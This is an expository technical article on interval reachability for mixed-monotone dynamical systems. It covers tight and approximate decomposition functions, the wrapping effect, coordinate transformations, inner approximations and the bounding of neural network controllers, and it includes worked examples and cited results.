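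This holds for every such y and z, so gᵢ is at most the minimum of fᵢ, which is the tight value. By the same argument, gᵢ is at least the tight value at the upper corner.

So for any given box, g moves the lower corner up no faster than the tight function does, and the upper corner down no faster. If both embedding systems start from the same box, the tight box stays inside the other one at all times. This is because if a face of the tight box touches the corresponding face of the other box from inside, monotonicity and the inequality above prevent it from crossing.

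It follows that every system with Lipschitz dynamics is mixed monotone. Knowing that a system is mixed monotone therefore gives almost no information about it, and the useful question is which decomposition function to use. Yang and Ozay draw a similar conclusion for discrete-time systems. They argue that reachability is fast because of some further property, such as derivatives of constant sign, that allows d to be written explicitly.

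The discrete-time formula takes the minimum and maximum over the whole box, without fixing any coordinate, because a discrete-time state can jump out of a box from anywhere inside it. The resulting box is the smallest one that contains the next states, but this is guaranteed for only one step. The first box usually includes states that the system cannot reach, and the second step carries those states forward too. In continuous time, a tight function gives the smallest boxes the embedding system can provide, but these can still be larger than necessary.

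### One system, four sets of bounds

For the system ẋ₁ = x₂² + 2, ẋ₂ = x₁, the first component of the tight decomposition function is the minimum of y₂² + 2 over [x₂, x̂₂] when x₂ ≤ x̂₂. This minimum is 2 if the interval contains zero, and otherwise the value at the endpoint nearer zero. When x̂₂ ≤ x₂, the first component is the maximum over [x̂₂, x₂], which is the value at the endpoint farther from zero. The second component is x₁ in both cases.

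Let both variables start between −0.5 and 0.5. The tight function bounds the initial rate of x₁ by 2 and 2.25, which is exact. With a linear correction,

d₁ = x̂₂² + 2 + c(x₂ − x̂₂),

the bounds are 2.25 − c and 2.25 + c, where c is the largest size of 2x₂ in the region for which the function has to be valid.

| Function used for the first component | Initial rate of x₁ | x₁ at t = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
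| Tight | 2 to 2.25 | 0 to 1.09 |
| Linear correction for x₂ between −0.5 and 0.5 (c = 1) | 1.25 to 3.25 | no valid bound |
| Linear correction for x₂ between −1 and 1 (c = 2) | 0.25 to 4.25 | −0.49 to 1.66 |
| Linear correction for x₂ between −5 and 5 (c = 10) | −7.75 to 12.25 | −3.27 to 4.51 |

At t = 0.25, the tight bounds on x₁ agree with the true range to two decimal places, while the last function gives a range seven times as wide.

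The function with c = 1 gives good bounds on the initial rate, but it is valid only while x₂ stays between −0.5 and 0.5. The upper corner starts at x₂ = 0.5 and moves up at a rate of 0.5, so it leaves this region immediately. An engineer therefore has to guess a larger region, compute the boxes and check that they stay inside it, because they are invalid if they leave. A region larger than necessary makes the boxes looser. With c = 2 the check succeeds, since x₂ stays between −0.62 and 0.77.

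### The price of tightness

Each evaluation of the tight function requires solving an optimization problem for every component. *Improving the Fidelity of Mixed-Monotone Reachable Set Approximations via State Transformations* (Abate and Coogan, 2020) does this numerically for a two-variable system, calling a Matlab optimizer at every time step. With more variables, this becomes slow and can also undermine the guarantee, because the optimizer may stop at a local minimum above the global minimum, which makes the lower corner move up too fast.

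Solving the problems by hand in advance avoids the optimizer, but the resulting formula is usually piecewise. A minimum over a box can lie at a corner, on an edge, on a face or in the interior, and each possibility may need its own expression. Each variable is at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between, so ten variables give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possibilities. Both Coogan and Abate et al. warn that the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of states and disturbances. Finding the right piece at each time step can then take so long that the speed advantage disappears.

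Some systems avoid this growth. If fᵢ is a sum of terms that each contain one variable, its minimum is the sum of the terms' separate minima. If the derivatives keep their signs, the minimum lies at a known corner. Yang and Ozay prove that the tight function then reduces to the simple one, which puts hats on the variables with negative derivatives.

### Between cheap and tight

Coogan writes that in practice most decomposition functions come from knowledge of the particular system or from derivative bounds. Abate and Coogan also combine two decomposition functions into a new one that takes the larger of their values at the lower corner and the smaller at the upper corner. The new function satisfies the definition because the maximum or minimum of two increasing functions is increasing, and likewise for decreasing ones.

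The box from the combined function always lies inside the intersection of the two separate boxes, and it can be strictly smaller because a tighter bound on one variable also improves the rates computed for the others from then on. Evaluating the combined function takes about as long as evaluating both functions. The method works well with linear corrections, since each choice of which variables to hat gives another function to combine. It doesn't help if one of the two functions is already tight.

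Khajenejad and Yong (2021), in *Tight Remainder-Form Decomposition Functions with Applications to Constrained Reachability*, search through these choices systematically. They write each component as f = g + h and choose h steep enough that the derivatives of g and h have constant, opposite signs. In the example above, h was 10x₂. They allow h to be nonlinear, but prove that a linear h with the smallest sufficient slopes always does at least as well. This leaves two candidate slopes per variable, the p and q from before. Khajenejad and Yong then take the best lower bound and the best upper bound over all combinations of these slopes.

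The smaller correction can give looser bounds. Suppose a function of one variable has slopes between −1 and 2 and rises from 0 to 1.5 over an interval of length 1. The usual rule leaves the variable unhatted because that needs the smaller correction, giving bounds of −1 and 2.5. Putting a hat on the variable gives tighter bounds of −0.5 and 2. Khajenejad and Yong's method would find the second pair. Its bounds are never looser than those of Yang and colleagues, whose function is one of the candidates, and its error shrinks at least in proportion to the width of the box. The method also covers some functions with infinitely steep slopes, provided that each slope is bounded above or below.

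Khajenejad and Yong call the search tractable because it takes a finite number of elementary operations, but that number doubles with every variable whose derivative changes sign. Ten such variables give 1,024 combinations for each component, and twenty give more than a million. For polynomial systems, *On the mixed monotonicity of polynomial functions* (2023) instead uses Gram matrices, which represent a polynomial as a quadratic form in its monomials.

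## Why the boxes can be loose, and how they are tightened

Even the boxes from a tight decomposition function can keep growing while the true reachable set stays the same size. The rotation ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁ is a simple example. Its decomposition function d = (x₂, −x̂₁) is already tight. Write p = x̂₁ − x₁ and q = x̂₂ − x₂ for the two widths of the box. Subtracting the equations for the lower corner from those for the upper corner gives

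dp/dt = q, dq/dt = p.

Each width makes the other grow, so if both start at 1, both equal e^t at time t. At t = π/2 the box is 4.8 wide, although the true set is again a unit square. After a full turn, at t = 2π, every state is back where it started, but the box is 535 wide.

Two corners cannot describe a tilted square. If the square turns by a small angle h, the smallest box around it has width cos h + sin h, or about 1 + h. The corners of this box are states the system cannot reach, but the next step turns the whole box, including these corners, and so requires a larger box. Ninety steps of one degree give a width of 4.68, while a single step of 90 degrees gives exactly 1. The embedding system behaves like infinitely many tiny steps, adding unreachable states at every instant. Numerical analysts call this the wrapping effect.

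Damping can hide the looseness of the box. Adding −ax₁ to the first equation and −ax₂ to the second pulls every state towards the origin, and the width becomes e^((1−a)t). The box shrinks when a = 2, but when a = 0.5 it grows without bound, even though every trajectory still spirals into the origin.

### Four sources of conservatism

In their paper on state transformations, Abate and Coogan list four sources of conservatism, the amount by which an over-approximation exceeds the reachable set:

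- The decomposition function is not tight.
- The decomposition function departs quickly from the dynamics as the two corners move apart. In the rotation, the second coordinate of the lower corner moves at the rate −x̂₁ instead of −x₁, so the difference is as large as the box is wide.
- The starting set is not a box, so the computation has to start from a box with extra states in it.
- The reachable set is not a box, so even the smallest box around it contains extra states.

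The second and fourth sources of looseness affect the rotation. At t = π/4 the true set is a diamond of area 1, and the smallest box around it has area 2, but the embedding system gives a box of area 4.8. For a monotone system d can equal f, which removes the second source, but the fourth usually remains. Better decomposition functions, including combined ones, can remove only the first source.

### Changing coordinates

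Abate and Coogan remedy the other three by computing boxes in different coordinates. They choose an invertible matrix T, write y = T⁻¹x, and build a decomposition function for the transformed system ẏ = T⁻¹f(Ty, w). A box in the y coordinates is a parallelogram in the original coordinates (a parallelotope in higher dimensions), with sides parallel to the columns of T. Each choice of T gives a parallelogram that contains the reachable set, so the intersection of several also contains it.

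They test this on the system ẋ₁ = x₁x₂ + w, ẋ₂ = x₁ + 1, with w between 0 and 0.25. The starting set is a parallelogram with corners (0, 0), (0.5, −0.25), (0.75, 0) and (0.25, 0.25), which fills half of the smallest box around it. Intersecting the results of ten transformations gives a region of area 1.71 at t = 1, about two and a half times the true reachable set's area of 0.67. Each transformation also needs its own decomposition function and simulation.

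Sometimes one transformation makes the system monotone. In

ẋ₁ = x₁ − x₂ + x₂³ + w, ẋ₂ = x₁ − x₂,

the derivative of the first rate with respect to x₂ changes sign. With y₁ = x₁ − x₂ and y₂ = x₂, the system becomes ẏ₁ = y₂³ + w, ẏ₂ = y₁, which is monotone. Two ordinary simulations then give the smallest parallelogram of that shape. Abate and Coogan found that intersecting it with a second, looser parallelogram still improved the bound, because the second one cut off corners of the first.

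The starting set can also be a union of parallelograms. Abate and Coogan divide a hexagon into three, bound the states reachable from each, and take the union of the results. Splitting a starting box into smaller boxes works the same way. For the rotation, a 32 × 32 grid of squares reduces the width of the bound at t = π/2 from 4.8 to 1.12, but the number of boxes again grows exponentially with the number of variables. Splitting the disturbance range doesn't help in this way, because a disturbance can move from one part of the range to another during the run.

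The rotation makes the widths of the boxes eventually grow at least as fast as e^t under any fixed linear change of coordinates. To avoid this growth, the coordinates would have to rotate with the states.

### Boxes inside the reachable set

Abate and colleagues also compute boxes that lie inside the reachable set, using the backward-time system ẋ = −f(x, w). If every state in a box B, run backward for a time T, lands in the starting set, then the system can reach every state in B at time T. To find such a box, they take a decomposition function D for the backward-time system and simulate

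dx/dt = −D(x, u, x̂, v)
dx̂/dt = −D(x̂, v, x, u)

from the corners of the starting box. The result is valid only if the lower corner stays below the upper one throughout. In an ordinary embedding system the corners cannot cross, but here they can, and then the method gives no inner box.

When no component fᵢ depends on its own xᵢ, a tight D comes directly from the tight forward function, as D(x, w, x̂, ŵ) = −d(x̂, ŵ, x, w). The rotation meets this condition. The widths of its inner box satisfy dp/dt = −q and dq/dt = −p, so they shrink as e^(−t):

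| Time | Width of inner box | Width of smallest box around the true set | Width of outer box |
|---|---|---|---|
| π/4 | 0.46 | 1.41 | 2.19 |
| π/2 | 0.21 | 1 | 4.81 |
| π | 0.04 | 1 | 23.1 |

If an inner box contains an unsafe state, the system can certainly reach that state, whereas an outer box may also contain states the system cannot reach. If the inner and outer boxes are close together, the outer one cannot be very loose. A large gap, as in the rotation, does not show whether the outer box is too large or the inner box is too small.

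### Neural network controllers

A neural network that steers a vehicle or robot maps the state x to a control input u = N(x), so the whole system is ẋ = f(x, N(x), w). The obvious way to bound its reachable states is to find the range of the network's outputs over the current box and treat u as a disturbance within that range. This is fast, but it ignores how the controller reacts to the state, much as a box ignores the relation between x₁ and x₂ in the rotation example.

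For the system ẋ = x + u, a network that computes u = −2x gives the closed loop ẋ = −x, so states that start between −1 and 1 are between −0.37 and 0.37 at t = 1. Over the starting interval, u ranges from −2 to 2. If the calculation allows any of these values at any state, the upper end initially rises at a rate of 3, and the bounds at t = 1 are −20.1 and 20.1. These bounds are loose because the calculation pairs x = 1 with u = 2, although the network returns −2 there.

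*Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) combines a decomposition function for the physical system with bounds from CROWN, an existing algorithm for verifying neural networks. CROWN encloses each neuron's activation function between two straight lines and works through the layers to get two linear functions of the state that lie below and above the network's output throughout a given box. The two functions are closer together when the box is smaller.

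These bounds depend on the state, so they can be evaluated on one face of the box at a time, which is all the embedding system requires. In the example above, the upper face is the single point x = 1, where u = −2, so the bounds become exact. With more variables, some of the interaction between the state and u is still lost. For example, if ẋ₁ = x₂ + u and u = −x₁ − x₂, then u lies between −2 and 0 on the face where x₁ = 1 and x₂ is between −1 and 1. Bounding x₂ and u separately puts ẋ₁ between −3 and 1, but x₂ cancels, so ẋ₁ is always −1 on this face.

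In *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023), Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan keep such cancellations by also bounding the derivatives of the physical system. They add each state variable's direct effect to its effect through the controller before computing any range. In the example, the coefficients of x₂, 1 and −1, cancel at this step. The method captures the first-order interaction but does not remove the error in the linear bounds on the network. They report better results than existing methods on several linear and nonlinear benchmarks, and tested how the method scales on a platoon of vehicles with up to 200 state variables.

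Their toolbox, ReachMM, runs on an ordinary processor. *immrax* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2024) describes a successor built on JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical code, runs it on graphics cards and computes derivatives automatically. The user writes down f, and immrax replaces each elementary operation with one that acts on intervals. The bounds depend on how the user writes the formula. For x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1, (x₁ + x₂)² gives the exact range, 0 to 4, but the expanded form, x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂², gives −2 to 4. *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy* (2023), which describes an earlier tool, compares these two forms and shows that cutting the input box into 1,024 pieces tightens the bounds.

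Graphics cards make splitting much cheaper, because they can process many pieces at once. Harapanahalli and colleagues timed both toolboxes on a four-variable vehicle model in which a neural network steers around an obstacle:

| Pieces of the starting box | ReachMM | immrax, processor | immrax, graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.048 s | 0.011 s | 0.018 s |
| 81 | 3.44 s | 0.63 s | 0.031 s |
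| 1,296 | 55.8 s | 11.1 s | 0.20 s |

Even the single box was tight enough to show that the vehicle avoids the obstacle. The times leave out compilation, which happens once.

Automatic derivatives let an optimizer adjust a controller based on how it changes the box. Harapanahalli and colleagues did this for a pendulum whose motor torque can be off by 2%. The optimizer adjusted the controller until the whole box of possible angles ended within 5 degrees of upright. The optimization took 2.6 seconds, after 148 seconds of set-up and compilation. The guarantee does not cover rounding errors, because immrax, the toolbox they used, does not bound them.

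### Shapes that turn with the system

In 2025 the group replaced the box itself. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2025), in *Parametric Reachable Sets Via Controlled Dynamical Embeddings*, describe an embedding system that can carry polytopes, ellipsoids and other shapes. For a polytope, the set at each time consists of all x with

α(x − c) ≤ y.

The centre c follows an ordinary trajectory of the system. Each row of the matrix α sets the direction of one face, and the matching entry of y sets that face's distance from the centre. If the rows of α point along the coordinate axes and never change, the set is a box.

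The directions may change in any smooth way, as long as the distances y grow fast enough to compensate. For a linear system ẋ = Ax, the distances don't need to grow if the directions follow dα/dt = −αA. The rate of change of α(x − c) is then −αA(x − c) + αA(x − c) = 0, so a state on a face stays on it. For the rotation, the faces turn with the square and the set is always exact.

For a nonlinear system, Harapanahalli and Coogan replace A with the Jacobian at the centre. This cancels the first-order part of the motion, and interval arithmetic bounds the rest, which is roughly proportional to the square of the set's width. The method therefore works best on small sets. They tested it on the Van der Pol oscillator, a two-variable system whose trajectories settle into a repeating loop. It took 0.008 seconds to prove that all trajectories from a small starting box pass back through that box after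 one circuit. An example that used ellipsoids for a four-variable robot arm took 18.6 seconds, because each of its 1,000 time steps required solving an optimization problem.

The Jacobian rule is not always the best over long periods. *Efficient Norm-Based Reachable Sets via Iterative Dynamic Programming* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2025) treats the motion of α as a control input and searches for the motion that makes the final set smallest. The algorithm simulates the embedding system forward, works backward to find how changes in α at each moment would affect the final volume, adjusts α and repeats. Every round gives a valid over-approximation for as long as its simulation runs, so the user can stop after any round.

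On the robot arm, the set grew too large in the first rounds for the simulation to finish. After five rounds the simulation reached the final time, and twenty rounds took 7.5 seconds. On a more strongly nonlinear Van der Pol oscillator, 1,500 rounds took 23.8 seconds, and the algorithm made the set larger early on, which made it smaller at the end. This is useful for proving that the system reaches a target, but a larger set along the way might touch an obstacle.

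These shapes also need more variables than boxes do. With 20 states, each set in the second paper needs 421 numbers, most of them in the 20 × 20 matrix α, compared with 40 for a box.

### Training a network to have tight bounds

All these methods take the system as given. When the function to be bounded is a neural network, it is also possible to train one that is easy to bound. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, build a network as the difference of two monotone networks, N = P − M. Both are monotone because they use the absolute values of their weights and increasing activation functions. A decomposition function is then d(x, x̂) = P(x) − M(x̂), and for inputs between a and b,

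P(a) − M(b) ≤ N(x) ≤ P(b) − M(a).

Computing the bounds takes two evaluations of the network, one at each corner.

Many pairs P and M give the same N but different bounds, so training minimizes the prediction error plus a penalty on the distance between the bounds. On a test function of one variable, the bounds were 1.82 times as wide as the sampled range of outputs without the penalty. With a moderate penalty, their width was within 0.5% of the sampled range, and the network was about as accurate as before. A penalty twenty times larger noticeably reduced accuracy.

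When Fingerhut and colleagues tested their eight-layer networks, the two-evaluation bounds took 0.21 milliseconds to compute and were tighter than CROWN's, which took 54 milliseconds. They were only 5.1% wider than the bounds from α-CROWN, which optimizes the lines that CROWN draws around each neuron and took 4.3 seconds. The two-evaluation bounds were much looser for shallow networks. With two layers, they were on average 5.9 times as wide as the sampled range, compared with 1.08 times for zonotopes on an ordinary network. Interval arithmetic applied layer by layer gives the same bounds as the two evaluations but took about ten times as long.

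Fingerhut and colleagues prove that the gap between the bounds is at least the total variation of N, the largest total amount its output can rise and fall as the inputs increase from a to b. Their example is 1 − |x − 1| on the interval from 0 to 2, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so its total variation is 2. Writing it as x − 2 max(x − 1, 0) gives bounds of −2 and 2. Writing it as min(x, 1) − max(x − 1, 0) gives −1 and 1, and no difference of two monotone functions gives narrower bounds. The tight decomposition function would give the true range, 0 to 1. The 0.5% result is consistent with this, because bounds can only come that close to the true range when the function hardly reverses direction within the input box.

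A network that predicts a system's next state can also bound its reachable set over many steps, using each box as the input for the next. Fingerhut and colleagues tried this on a model of connected tanks, and the boxes stayed close to the sampled states. But that system is cooperative, so the boxes loosen little from one step to the next. A network that reproduced the rotation in steps of one degree would give a box 4.68 times too wide after ninety steps, even if its bounds were exact at every step.
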